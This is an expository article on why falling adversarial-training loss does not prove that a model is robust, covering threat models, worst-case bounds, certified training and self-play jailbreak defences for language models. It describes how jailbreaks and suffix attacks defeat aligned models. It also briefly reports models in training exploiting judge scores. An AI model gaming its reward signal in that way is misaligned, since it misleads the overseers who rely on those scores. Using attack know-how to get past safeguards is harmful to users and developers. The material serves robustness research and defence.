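# Whether falling adversarial-training loss shows that an AI system is robust

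## What adversarial training measures and what a robustness claim says

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack searches for altered inputs on which the model fails, and the model learns to give the right output on them. Engineers track progress through the training loss, the average penalty for the model's errors on those inputs. This loss usually falls, which shows that the model is getting better at withstanding the attack used in training. That is not enough to show that the model is robust, because a claim of robustness covers every attack of a stated kind, including attacks that nobody tried during training.

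Security researchers concentrate on the worst case because, as Nicholas Carlini explains in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, if someone trying hard to make a model fail cannot do so, the model will not fail by chance either. A model that answers thousands of ordinary questions safely, however, can still fail on the one phrasing an attacker picks.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

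Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Carlini shows a case in which an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence after an alteration that people can barely see.

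*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of adversarial examples based on simple addition. A unit in a network multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the unit has *n* inputs and its weights have average size *m*, nudging every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε*mn*. An image has thousands of pixels, so nudges too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

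Language models fail in a similar way. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an automated search for text that makes a model comply when a user appends it to such a request. They had full access to the target model's internals and looked for a single string that would work for any such request. The strings reliably made the target model comply, and to a notable degree they also worked on other models whose internals the search had no access to.

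A model can only be called robust relative to a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has, and what counts as a failure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard terms for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send inputs and read outputs. White-box attacks make generous assumptions about what the attacker knows, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system would fare against the worst possible adversary.

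For images, a common threat model lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and counts a wrong label as a failure. This test is too narrow to cover some known attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers fooled road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on the signs, which changes pixels by far more than 8. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

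Two kinds of attack dominate work on language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. (Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect, and speak of direct prompt injection when the attacker is the system's own user.)

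Jailbreaks have no natural counterpart to the pixel limit. Replacing a cat photograph with a dog photograph isn't an attack, so the image threat model has to keep the alteration small. But harmful output is a failure whatever prompt produced it, and Rando and colleagues observe that researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything. *SelfDefend* (2024), a paper on defending language models, defines such a threat model mathematically. The attacker searches all prompts that the model's vocabulary can form for the one most likely to produce a response that a judge will class as a successful jailbreak. The definition assumes black-box access and an accurate judge. The second assumption is shakier because the judge is usually another language model. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless answer, and that attackers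 may be able to fool the judges too.

### One step of adversarial training

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a training attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Given a photograph labelled "cat", the attack first changes each pixel value by a random amount of up to 8. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that would raise the loss for each pixel, shifts every pixel by 2 in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that is more than 8 from its original value. It does this seven times. A pixel that started at 120 ends up between 112 and 128, and the photograph still looks like a cat to a person.

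In the training half, the program computes the loss on the altered photograph, with "cat" still as the correct label, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower that loss. When it returns to this photograph after working through others, it runs the attack again from a new starting point, because the model has changed and the old alteration may no longer be the damaging one. Carlini points out that both halves use the same tool, which training applies to the parameters to lower the loss and the attack applies to the input to raise it.

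The method works because of the search. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made adversarial training practical with a fast one-step attack, tried training on random noise instead. Without adversarial training, their type of network misclassified 89.4% of the handwritten digits altered by the attack. Networks trained on random noise of the same size did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on the attack's alterations reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

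For a language model, the same loop runs on prompts. The loss is high when the model gives a harmful answer a higher probability than a refusal. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so some methods alter the numbers that encode the prompt inside the model rather than its words.

### The objective

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum. The maximum, here called *M*, is the highest loss that any allowed alteration can reach on one input:

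$$M(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training then looks for the parameters that minimise the average of *M* over inputs:

$$\min_{\theta} \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[M(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and δ is an alteration to the input. 𝒮 is the set of alterations that the threat model allows, such as all changes of at most 8 per pixel. *L* is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the altered input. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is zero when that probability is one and about 0.69 when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed alteration of each input.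 𝔼 is the average of this loss over 𝒟, the distribution that the inputs come from, and the outer minimum means choosing θ to make this average as small as possible.

The worst-case loss ρ(θ) is the loss under the worst alteration of each input, averaged over inputs. Because it is an average, a model can have a low ρ(θ) and still fail badly on rare inputs.

Nobody can compute ρ(θ) for a large network by trying every case. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which can take up to 17 values within the limit of 8, and the number of allowed alterations of one photograph therefore runs to about 3,780 digits. A training run computes something else:

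$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i+\hat{\delta}_i, y_i)$$

The training loss is the average over the *n* inputs in the training set, where $\hat{\delta}_i$ is the alteration the training attack found for input *i*. The loss from that alteration cannot exceed the true maximum for the input, so the training loss is at most the worst-case loss on the same inputs.

### Four quantities

Discussions of robustness often slide between the training loss, the worst-case loss and two further numbers.

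| Quantity | Inputs | Alterations | What it averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The training set | Those the training attack found | Loss |
| Loss on fresh data | Inputs kept out of training | Those the training attack finds there | Loss |
| Attack success rate | A chosen test set | Those a named attack finds, often a different attack | Failures |
| Worst-case loss, ρ(θ) | The whole distribution 𝒟 | The most damaging one allowed for each input | Loss |

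Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, divide the gap between training and the worst case into two errors. The training set covers the real range of inputs poorly, and the search misses the most damaging alteration. They argue that work on language models has dealt with the search but neglected the coverage, which would explain why a model can refuse an elaborate optimised attack and then comply when someone translates the request or puts it into the past tense.

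Measuring loss on fresh data helps with the coverage error, provided that the fresh inputs really differ from the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of check in 2014, when they monitored the error on altered images outside the training set to decide when to stop training. Fresh data does little about the search error, because the same attack alters both the training images and the new ones, and whatever it misses on the first it will probably miss on the second.

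The attack success rate measures how often the model fails, so it can move differently from any loss. Suppose training raises the probability of the right label on an altered image from 5% to 40%. The loss drops from 3.0 to 0.9, but the model still gives the wrong answer if another label has 45%. The success rate also depends heavily on the attack, so a reported rate means very little unless the attack is named. Hu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained version of the Llama 3 language model on 100 harmful behaviours. The suffix search of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 4% of them, while an attack that uses a second language model to write likely-sounding prompts succeeded on 88%.

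Safety evaluations mostly report attack success rates or, for classifiers, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures robustness under jailbreak attacks that its designers select using a taxonomy. These results are closer than training loss to what users of the system care about. However, they cover only the attacks tested, and the worst case over all allowed attacks is at least as bad.

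### The case for relying on the loss

Mądry and colleagues give the best argument for inferring robustness from the loss. Earlier defences were designed against particular known attacks and gave no guarantee against new ones. But if ρ(θ), the average over inputs of the highest reachable loss, is close to zero, then on nearly every input no allowed alteration can raise the loss much, and the label stays right whether the alteration comes from a known attack or a new one. Mądry and colleagues write that a model with a "(nearly) vanishing risk" is "perfectly robust to attacks specified by our attack model", and that a small adversarial loss "gives a *guarantee* that no allowed attack will fool the network". This follows from the definition of ρ, except that "perfectly" goes slightly too far for a risk that only nearly vanishes, since a low average still allows a high loss on rare inputs.

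Applying it to a real training run assumes that the training loss is close to ρ(θ), and Mądry and colleagues rely on experiment to support this. They started their attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, and it kept ending at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. On that view, the training loss is near the true maximum, so they took the steady fall in their own training loss to mean that training was "producing an increasingly robust classifier".

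They also write that one can never be certain that a given attack finds the most damaging example, and that their own search does not rule out isolated alterations with a much higher loss. They distinguish a falling loss from a small one, and their results show why. The loss on CIFAR-10 fell steadily, yet the finished network mislabelled 54% of the test photographs under their strongest attack. The abstract of the 2017 text describes a guarantee that would protect against "any adversary", which the version published in 2018 changes to "a well-defined class of adversaries". The later wording is the accurate one, because the formula covers only the alterations in 𝒮.

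A robustness claim is weakest where it infers the true maximum loss from the measured loss. A low training loss can mean that no damaging alteration exists or that the search failed to find one, and the two look the same on a training curve. Mądry and colleagues saw the second case when they trained networks against a one-step attack with a large allowed change. The networks learned to handle that attack's examples but had no robustness against the multi-step version.

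## What a low training loss implies mathematically

Let $L_i(\delta)$ be the model's loss on training input *i* under alteration δ, and let $\hat{\delta}_i$ again be the alteration that the training attack found. No single alteration can give a higher loss than the worst one, so the same holds for the average over all *n* inputs:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\hat{\delta}_i)}_{\text{training loss}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L_i(\delta)}_{\text{worst-case loss on the same inputs}}$$

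The training loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A high training loss proves that the model is weak, because the attack has found damaging inputs, but a low training loss is compatible with any worst-case loss above it. Proving robustness requires an upper bound, which is a computable number at least as large as the worst-case loss. Some methods compute such bounds, usually called certificates.

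The measured loss can be far below the worst-case loss. Suppose a model fails on exactly 1 of 1,000 allowed alterations of each input, and the attack tries 20 different ones at random. The attack finds the damaging alteration with probability 20/1,000, so it succeeds on about 2% of inputs, whereas trying all 1,000 would succeed on every input. If the loss is 5 on the damaging alteration and 0.01 on all others, the measured loss is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 5, or about 0.11, and the worst-case loss is 5.

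Now suppose that before training, the same model failed on 200 of the 1,000 alterations. Twenty random tries would then have found a failure on about 99% of inputs, so training has cut the measured failure rate from 99% to 2%. This is a real improvement against an attacker who picks alterations at random, who now needs about 500 tries per input instead of 5. But the worst-case failure rate is still 100%, because an attacker who knows which alteration to use succeeds every time.

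Gradient-based attacks search far better than random draws, so the gap in a real training run may be much smaller than in this example. But the training loss always equals the worst-case loss minus the gap, so it can fall because the worst-case loss shrinks or because the gap grows. Training moves the parameters towards a lower loss in whichever way is easier. The gap can grow through gradient masking, where the model's gradients no longer lead the attack to failures that still exist.

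### What an exact search would prove

If the attack always found the most damaging alteration, a small loss would limit the number of failures. Take a classifier with two classes and the cross-entropy loss. The model picks the wrong label only if it gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, and then the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.693. Markov's inequality states that if a quantity is never negative and has average *a*, it can reach a value *t* or more in at most a share *a*/*t* of cases. Therefore

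$$\text{share of inputs an attacker can make fail} \;\le\; \frac{\text{mean worst-case loss}}{\ln 2}$$

If the mean worst-case loss is 0.05, the share of training examples misclassified under worst-case perturbations is at most 0.05/0.693, or about 7%. The same bound holds with more than two classes, because the model chooses a wrong label only if that label is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct label's probability is still at most 1/2.

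The upper bound on the failure rate reaches 100% at a mean loss of 0.693, so a fall from 2.0 to 0.8 would guarantee nothing about that rate, even with a perfect search. If the mean loss were 0.05 on a training set of 10,000 harmful requests, some allowed alteration could still defeat the model on up to about 720 of them.

### From the training loss to a robustness claim

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, break down the difference between a classifier's true and measured failure rates under attack. They start from the true rate $R_1$, the share of inputs that the model mislabels under some alteration that people would barely notice. Nobody can compute $R_1$, and they describe three compromises that lead to a computable number. $R_2$ covers only alterations in a precisely defined set, such as those within a pixel limit. $R_3$ counts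 failures at the alteration in that set that maximises a stand-in loss such as cross-entropy. $R_4$ counts failures at whatever alteration a particular attack finds. The total error is the sum of three differences:

$$R_1 - R_4 = (R_1 - R_2) + (R_2 - R_3) + (R_3 - R_4)$$

All four rates are averages over the true distribution of inputs, so the breakdown has no term for the error from using finite data. A developer who reasons from the training loss needs such a term, because that loss is computed on a fixed set of examples.

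| Gap | What training uses | What a robustness claim needs | Does the breakdown by Xia and colleagues include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The alteration the attack found | The most damaging allowed alteration | Yes |
| Data | A fixed training set | The whole distribution of inputs | No |
| Attack set | Alterations in 𝒮 | Everything a real attacker might do | Yes |
| Loss | A smooth loss that gradients can lower | The failure that people care about | Yes, for the attack's choice of alteration |

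### Finite data

Even an exact search would cover only the inputs in the training set. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, even in a simple model of the data. No training algorithm or type of model removes this gap, because a smaller sample lacks the necessary information. They found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets.

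The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that its members can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a class with a finite VC dimension can be learned from enough examples. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) constructs a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that cannot be learned robustly from any number of examples if the learner has to choose a classifier from the class. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), this includes learners that choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the training data. Adversarial training with a perfect search would aim to do much the same.

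In a small example, there are 300 points, and every classifier in the class has a damaging alteration at exactly 100 of them, its weak points. The data come from only 200 of the points, chosen at random, and one classifier in the class is safe on all 200. A learner that has seen 100 of the 200 can find a classifier with no weak points among them, so its worst-case training error is zero. That classifier's 100 weak points must then lie among the 200 points the learner has not seen, half of which belong to the data. The learner cannot tell which half, so it ends up with a classifier that is weak on about 50 of the 200 data points, a worst-case error of 25%. The class in the paper contains a group of classifiers for each of infinitely many point sets of increasing size, so any fixed number of examples is too small for some of them.

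This construction is artificial and does not predict how neural networks behave on photographs. But it shows that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee that minimizing worst-case error on the training data leads to low worst-case error on new data, however large the training set. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* also shows that a learner can always succeed when the VC dimension is finite if it may output a classifier from outside the class, though it sometimes needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with that dimension.

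Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, are more optimistic. They split the expected loss under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether altering the input changes the model's prediction. Stability does not depend on the correct label, so training can improve it with unlabelled data, which are usually cheaper. They show that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning, and their method improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites an earlier proof that more training data can widen the gap in performance on new data between a robust model and a standard one.

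For language models, Hu and colleagues try to close the data gap by training on prompts that a second model generates, and they prove a bound for this approach. Suppose the worst-case loss on any prompt never exceeds *B*, and the probabilities that the generated and real prompt distributions give to any event differ by at most ε. Then the average worst-case losses on generated and real prompts differ by at most 2*B*ε. If *B* is 10, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.05 requires an ε of 0.0025, which is a very close match. Hu and colleagues assume this match in the theorem. They also take the worst-case loss on each prompt as given, so the theorem does not help with the search gap.

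Testing on fresh inputs can quantify the data gap for one attack. If the attack fails on all 300 inputs drawn at random from the distribution, the developer can be about 95% confident that its success rate on that distribution is below 1%, because an attack with a true rate of 1% would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This bound would not apply to inputs that a real attacker selects.

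### Alterations outside the trained set

Enlarging the set of allowed alterations can raise the maximum loss but never lower it, so a bound for one set gives no bound for a larger one. Xia and colleagues describe an extreme case, a two-class classifier that never fails within the searched set but always fails once the attacker may use any change that people would barely notice. They point out that real attackers have no reason to stay within the set. Networks also make mistakes when someone slightly rotates or shifts an image, which can change individual pixels by more than a per-pixel limit allows.

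In some language-model training, the set of allowed alterations is unbounded. Hu and colleagues alter the numbers that encode a prompt inside the model and place no limit on the size of the alteration, so only the number of search steps limits the attack. The maximum is then taken over every possible encoding, including those that no text could produce, and there is little reason to think that a short search comes near it. The training loss therefore measures how well the model withstands a search of that length from the starting points used in training, and is not a good estimate of the worst case over any clearly defined set.

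### A loss that stands in for the failure

Attacks try to raise a smooth loss because gradients can't directly guide a search for a wrong label. With three or more labels, the alteration with the highest loss may not cause a failure. For example, one alteration might leave the correct label with a probability of 40% and two other labels with 30% each. The loss is 0.92, but the model is still right. Another might leave the correct label with 48% and a wrong one with 52%. The loss is lower, at 0.73, but the model is wrong. An exact search for the highest loss returns the first alteration and so misses the failure.

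Xia and colleagues saw signs of this on a network that had gone through adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Some failed attacks raised the loss as much as successful ones, but the probability spread over several wrong labels, none of which became more likely than the correct one. They suggest that this may be the only part of the error that evaluators can remove completely, by choosing a better loss for the attack. The example also shows that $R_3 - R_4$, the part they attribute to imperfect search, can be negative. An imperfect search might stop at the second alteration and find a failure that the exact search misses. The parts therefore can't be treated as separate shortfalls that add up. However, $R_4$ can never exceed $R_2$, because every failure it counts comes from an allowed alteration.

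*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) studies whether lowering a stand-in loss under attack also lowers the error rate under attack. A loss is adversarially consistent if every sequence of classifiers that brings the worst-case loss down to its minimum also brings the worst-case error rate down to its minimum. When the minimum worst-case cross-entropy is zero, Markov's inequality shows that driving the loss to zero also drives the error rate to zero. If the allowed alterations can turn inputs of one class into inputs of the other, the loss may be unable to reach zero, and consistency can fail.

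For example, suppose an attacker can turn any input into any other, and half of the inputs are labelled "cat" and half "dog", at random. Model A gives "cat" a probability of 50.1% on every input, so it classifies all the cats correctly and all the dogs incorrectly whatever the attacker does. Its error rate is 50%, the best possible here. Model B gives "cat" a probability of 50.1% on some inputs and 49.9% on the rest. The attacker can always turn an input into one that B classifies incorrectly, so B's error rate is 100%. Yet the mean worst-case loss is 0.693 for A and 0.695 for B. If B's two probabilities move closer to 50% without reaching it, its loss approaches the minimum but its error rate stays at 100%.

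Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, call it alarming that a family of losses in practical use lacks consistency under attack, a result they credit to Meunier and colleagues. However, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes a finding that such failures are "rather atypical". If the data distribution is smooth enough, a loss is consistent whenever the best classifier under attack is unique in a certain technical sense. The cat-and-dog example violates this condition because "always cat" and "always dog" do equally well. The same paper notes that these results do not include rates of convergence, so they can't be used to convert a given loss into an error rate.

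With language models, the training loss is an even looser proxy for robustness. The loss that Hu and colleagues use compares the probabilities of one harmful response and one refusal, but a model can give a harmful answer in many other ways. Because responses are sampled, an attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. If a particular refusal to the worst possible prompt has a loss of 0.05, the model gives that refusal with a probability of 95%. An attacker who sends the prompt 20 times then has a 63% chance of getting at least one different answer.

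### Training against an attacker that learns

In some methods, the attacker is a language model that learns alongside the model it attacks. The loss is then even harder to interpret, because it depends on two changing systems. Let $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the defender's average reward when the attacker writes prompts using policy $\pi_A$ and the defender answers them using policy $\pi_D$, where a policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing what to write. $V$ can rise, and the defender's loss fall, because the defender has improved or because the attacker has become weaker.

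Suppose an attacker first splits its attempts evenly between role-play and translation into another language, and the defender fails on 40% of each. Later the attacker uses only role-play, and the defender now fails on 5% of role-play prompts but 60% of translated ones. The failure rate in training has dropped from 40% to 5%, but an attacker who chooses the better method now succeeds 60% of the time, up from 40%.

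Game theorists call the missing quantity exploitability. For the attacker's side of the game it is

$$E(\pi_A, \pi_D) = V(\pi_A, \pi_D) - \min_{\pi'_A} V(\pi'_A, \pi_D)$$

Exploitability is how much further the best possible attacker could lower the defender's reward than the current attacker does. In the example, it is 55 percentage points of failure rate. It is another form of the search gap from the central inequality and is just as hard to compute. Finding a stronger attack sets a lower bound on exploitability, but a failed attack does not show that it is small.

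### The equilibrium guarantee of Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a training method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request into a harder prompt. As defender, it answers that prompt, and a separate judge model labels the result. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender scores when it avoids both. This core part of the reward is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

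Suppose the defender scores −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one. Then at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, the defender responds safely to every prompt. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, an attacker who always sent it would reduce the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender would score −1 at equilibrium. But a defender who refused every request would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, so the policies would not be an equilibrium.

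The argument is valid for the game it describes, provided that the judge is accurate, a refusal never earns less than zero, and the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. If the defender samples its responses, an equilibrium guarantees only that its average reward on each prompt is at least zero. A defender meets this condition if half its answers to a prompt are helpful and safe, worth 1 each, and the other half are unsafe, worth −1 each. It can be part of an equilibrium if the attacker prefers some other prompt on which the best available reply is a refusal worth zero. Liu and colleagues turned sampling off for their safety tests, but many deployed models sample.

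The actual training objective departs further from the proof because it also rewards following a format and, for the attacker, preserving the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as constraints on the policies each player may use, and they state that the theorem still applies. That claim needs more support, because the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt. The constraints rule out this defender by forbidding it to refuse harmless requests, and they seem to rule out this attacker by requiring it to remain capable of writing harmless prompts. Repairing the proof would require at least the assumption that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt.

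Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Coming close would be enough if responses are fixed. Suppose the attacker could gain at most *a* by changing its policy and the defender at most *d*. Refusing everything earns at least 0, so the defender's current reward is at least −*d*, and no prompt can bring it below −(*a* + *d*). If *a* + *d* is less than 1, no prompt draws an unsafe response. But a training curve does not show *a*, the exploitability. For example, if a defender earns a steady 0.9 in training but would respond unsafely to one prompt that the attacker never sends, exploitability is 1.9, and the curve looks the same as it would if that prompt did not exist.

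In the experiments, the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training moved towards the safe region that the theory predicts. The defender was less safe in their tests with other attacks. For the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the success rate of PAIR, which uses a language model to refine a prompt over repeated attempts, fell from 30.5% before training to 18.5% afterwards. The rate for AutoDAN, which searches for prompts by optimisation, fell from 55.5% to 33.6%. Both attacks send a single prompt, so in principle the trained attacker could have found the same prompts. A different judge scored these tests, which may explain part of the difference from the training figures. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded in 80% of cases, down from 88%, but the single-prompt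 game doesn't cover attacks of this kind.

A good training curve can be misleading. In one comparison of training methods, training only the defender on a fixed collection of attacks quickly produced near-perfect harmlessness during training. The defender also won more often on refusals than it did in self-play, where the attacker changed during training and made the task harder. But on adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the fixed attacks gave harmful answers 51.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the self-play version.

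Attackers tend to narrow their methods. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that did not change, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic from a list of 35. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6, though most of the list was still little used.

### Separate models and swapped rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) argues that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker wins if it gets the defender to produce gibberish, because gibberish neither helps with a harmless request nor steers a harmful one towards safe information. Training can then settle on gibberish without teaching the defender much about real attacks.

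AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models and changes the attacker's reward. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. A judge also checks that the rewritten prompt keeps the original meaning. Since the attacker's and defender's rewards are no longer exact opposites, both can rise at once, and a rising defender reward no longer means that the attacker is doing worse.

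Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each policy can assign its probabilities freely. The result applies to a defender that knows the original request and whether it was harmful, which a deployed model has to guess from the prompt. The objective also penalises each player for moving far from its starting model. This keeps the attacker's prompts readable, so the game largely excludes attackers who write unreadable strings. The penalty on the defender also means that any response the starting model could give, including a harmful one, keeps some probability at the equilibrium, however small.

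They then ran several attacks on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on the Self-RedTeam version that Liu and colleagues had released, and on their own version. The test requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. TAP, like PAIR, produces readable prompts, and the suffix search is the one from Zou and colleagues. The last row gives results for AdvGame's own trained attacker, which counts as successful if any of ten attempts works.

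| Attack success rate | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Suffix search | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

These results are further evidence that Self-RedTeam had not reached a safe equilibrium, since an attacker from a different game defeated its defender on about four requests in ten. The rates depend on the test setup. PAIR succeeded on 37.2% of requests here but on 18.5% in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and the two groups also report different rates for the original model. AdvGame did much better against readable prompts, but the suffix search still succeeded against it on a quarter of requests, more than twice the rate of AdvGame's own attacker. This is consistent with AdvGame's training, which excluded unreadable attacks.

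Paulus and colleagues also tested an attacker that learned only the output format and did not get better at attacking. The success rate of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts rose from 8.5% to 16.6%, while that of HarmBench's precomputed attacks hardly changed, at 4.7% and 5.1%. In another version, the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing two responses. The validation curves showed higher rewards for both players, yet the success rate rose to 14.1% for HarmBench's attacks and 30.8% for WildJailbreak's prompts. Paulus and colleagues call the apparent improvement misleading because a different judge produced each set of curves. They suspect that the models had learned to exploit the separate scores.

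## Certificates: losses that bound the worst case from above

Adversarial training minimises a number that is never larger than the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises a number that is never smaller. For each training input *i*, a program computes an upper bound $U_i$ on the loss that any allowed alteration can cause, and training lowers the average of these bounds:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L_i(\delta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i$$

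A low value therefore proves robustness on the training inputs. By the earlier Markov calculation, if the bound averages 0.05, no allowed attack, known or new, can make the model mislabel more than about 7% of those inputs.

The upper bound equals the worst-case loss plus a gap. Training can lower the bound by making the model more robust or by shrinking the gap, and either way the worst-case loss cannot exceed the bound. It can exceed the adversarial training loss.

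Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show how an attack can miss a failure. An attack with 200 gradient steps and 10 random restarts could not change a small network's label for a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found an alteration within the attack's limit that made the network classify the digit as a two.

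### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues studied, is the simplest way to compute an upper bound. It starts with the pixels and works through the layers, replacing every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it.

Take a network with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units, *a* and *b*, and both apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

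$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = a + b - 0.5$$

The output *m* is the margin, the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", so the network answers "cat" when *m* is positive. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Value on the original image | Interval under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
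| $a$ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| $b$ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| $m$ | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 |

The margin cannot fall below 0.3, so no allowed alteration changes the label. With two classes the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, so the loss is at most 0.55. The true worst case is easy to find here. Since $x_1$ is never smaller than $x_2$, the margin simplifies to $2x_1 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.5, so the worst-case loss is 0.47. A weak attack that only lowers $x_1$ to 0.55 would give a loss of 0.44.

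If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3, the interval for *m* starts at −0.1, so the method can no longer rule out "dog". But the true lowest margin is 0.1, so the network is still robust. The interval is too wide because it combines the lowest value of *a* with the lowest value of *b*, and no single image produces both. The lowest *a* requires both pixels to be as dark as possible, while the lowest *b* requires $x_2$ to be at least as bright as $x_1$.

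Interval arithmetic treats two quantities as independent even when they depend on the same input. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, it gives *x* − *x* a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. In a deep network, these overestimates build up from layer to layer.

Training can remove much of the looseness in interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues started with an allowed change of zero and raised it slowly, and the networks adapted so that their intervals became narrow. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 per pixel, interval bounds alone proved that the trained network's worst-case error rate was at most 68.44%. A far slower solver lowered this bound only to 67.96%. The training method is also fast. On a small network for handwritten digits, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for adversarial training.

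By the end of training, their loss gives a weight of one half each to the interval bound and the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The ordinary loss is never negative, so the interval bound is at most twice the total. A low total therefore still limits the worst-case loss, but the limit is twice as high as it would be if the total were the interval bound alone.

### Tighter bounds

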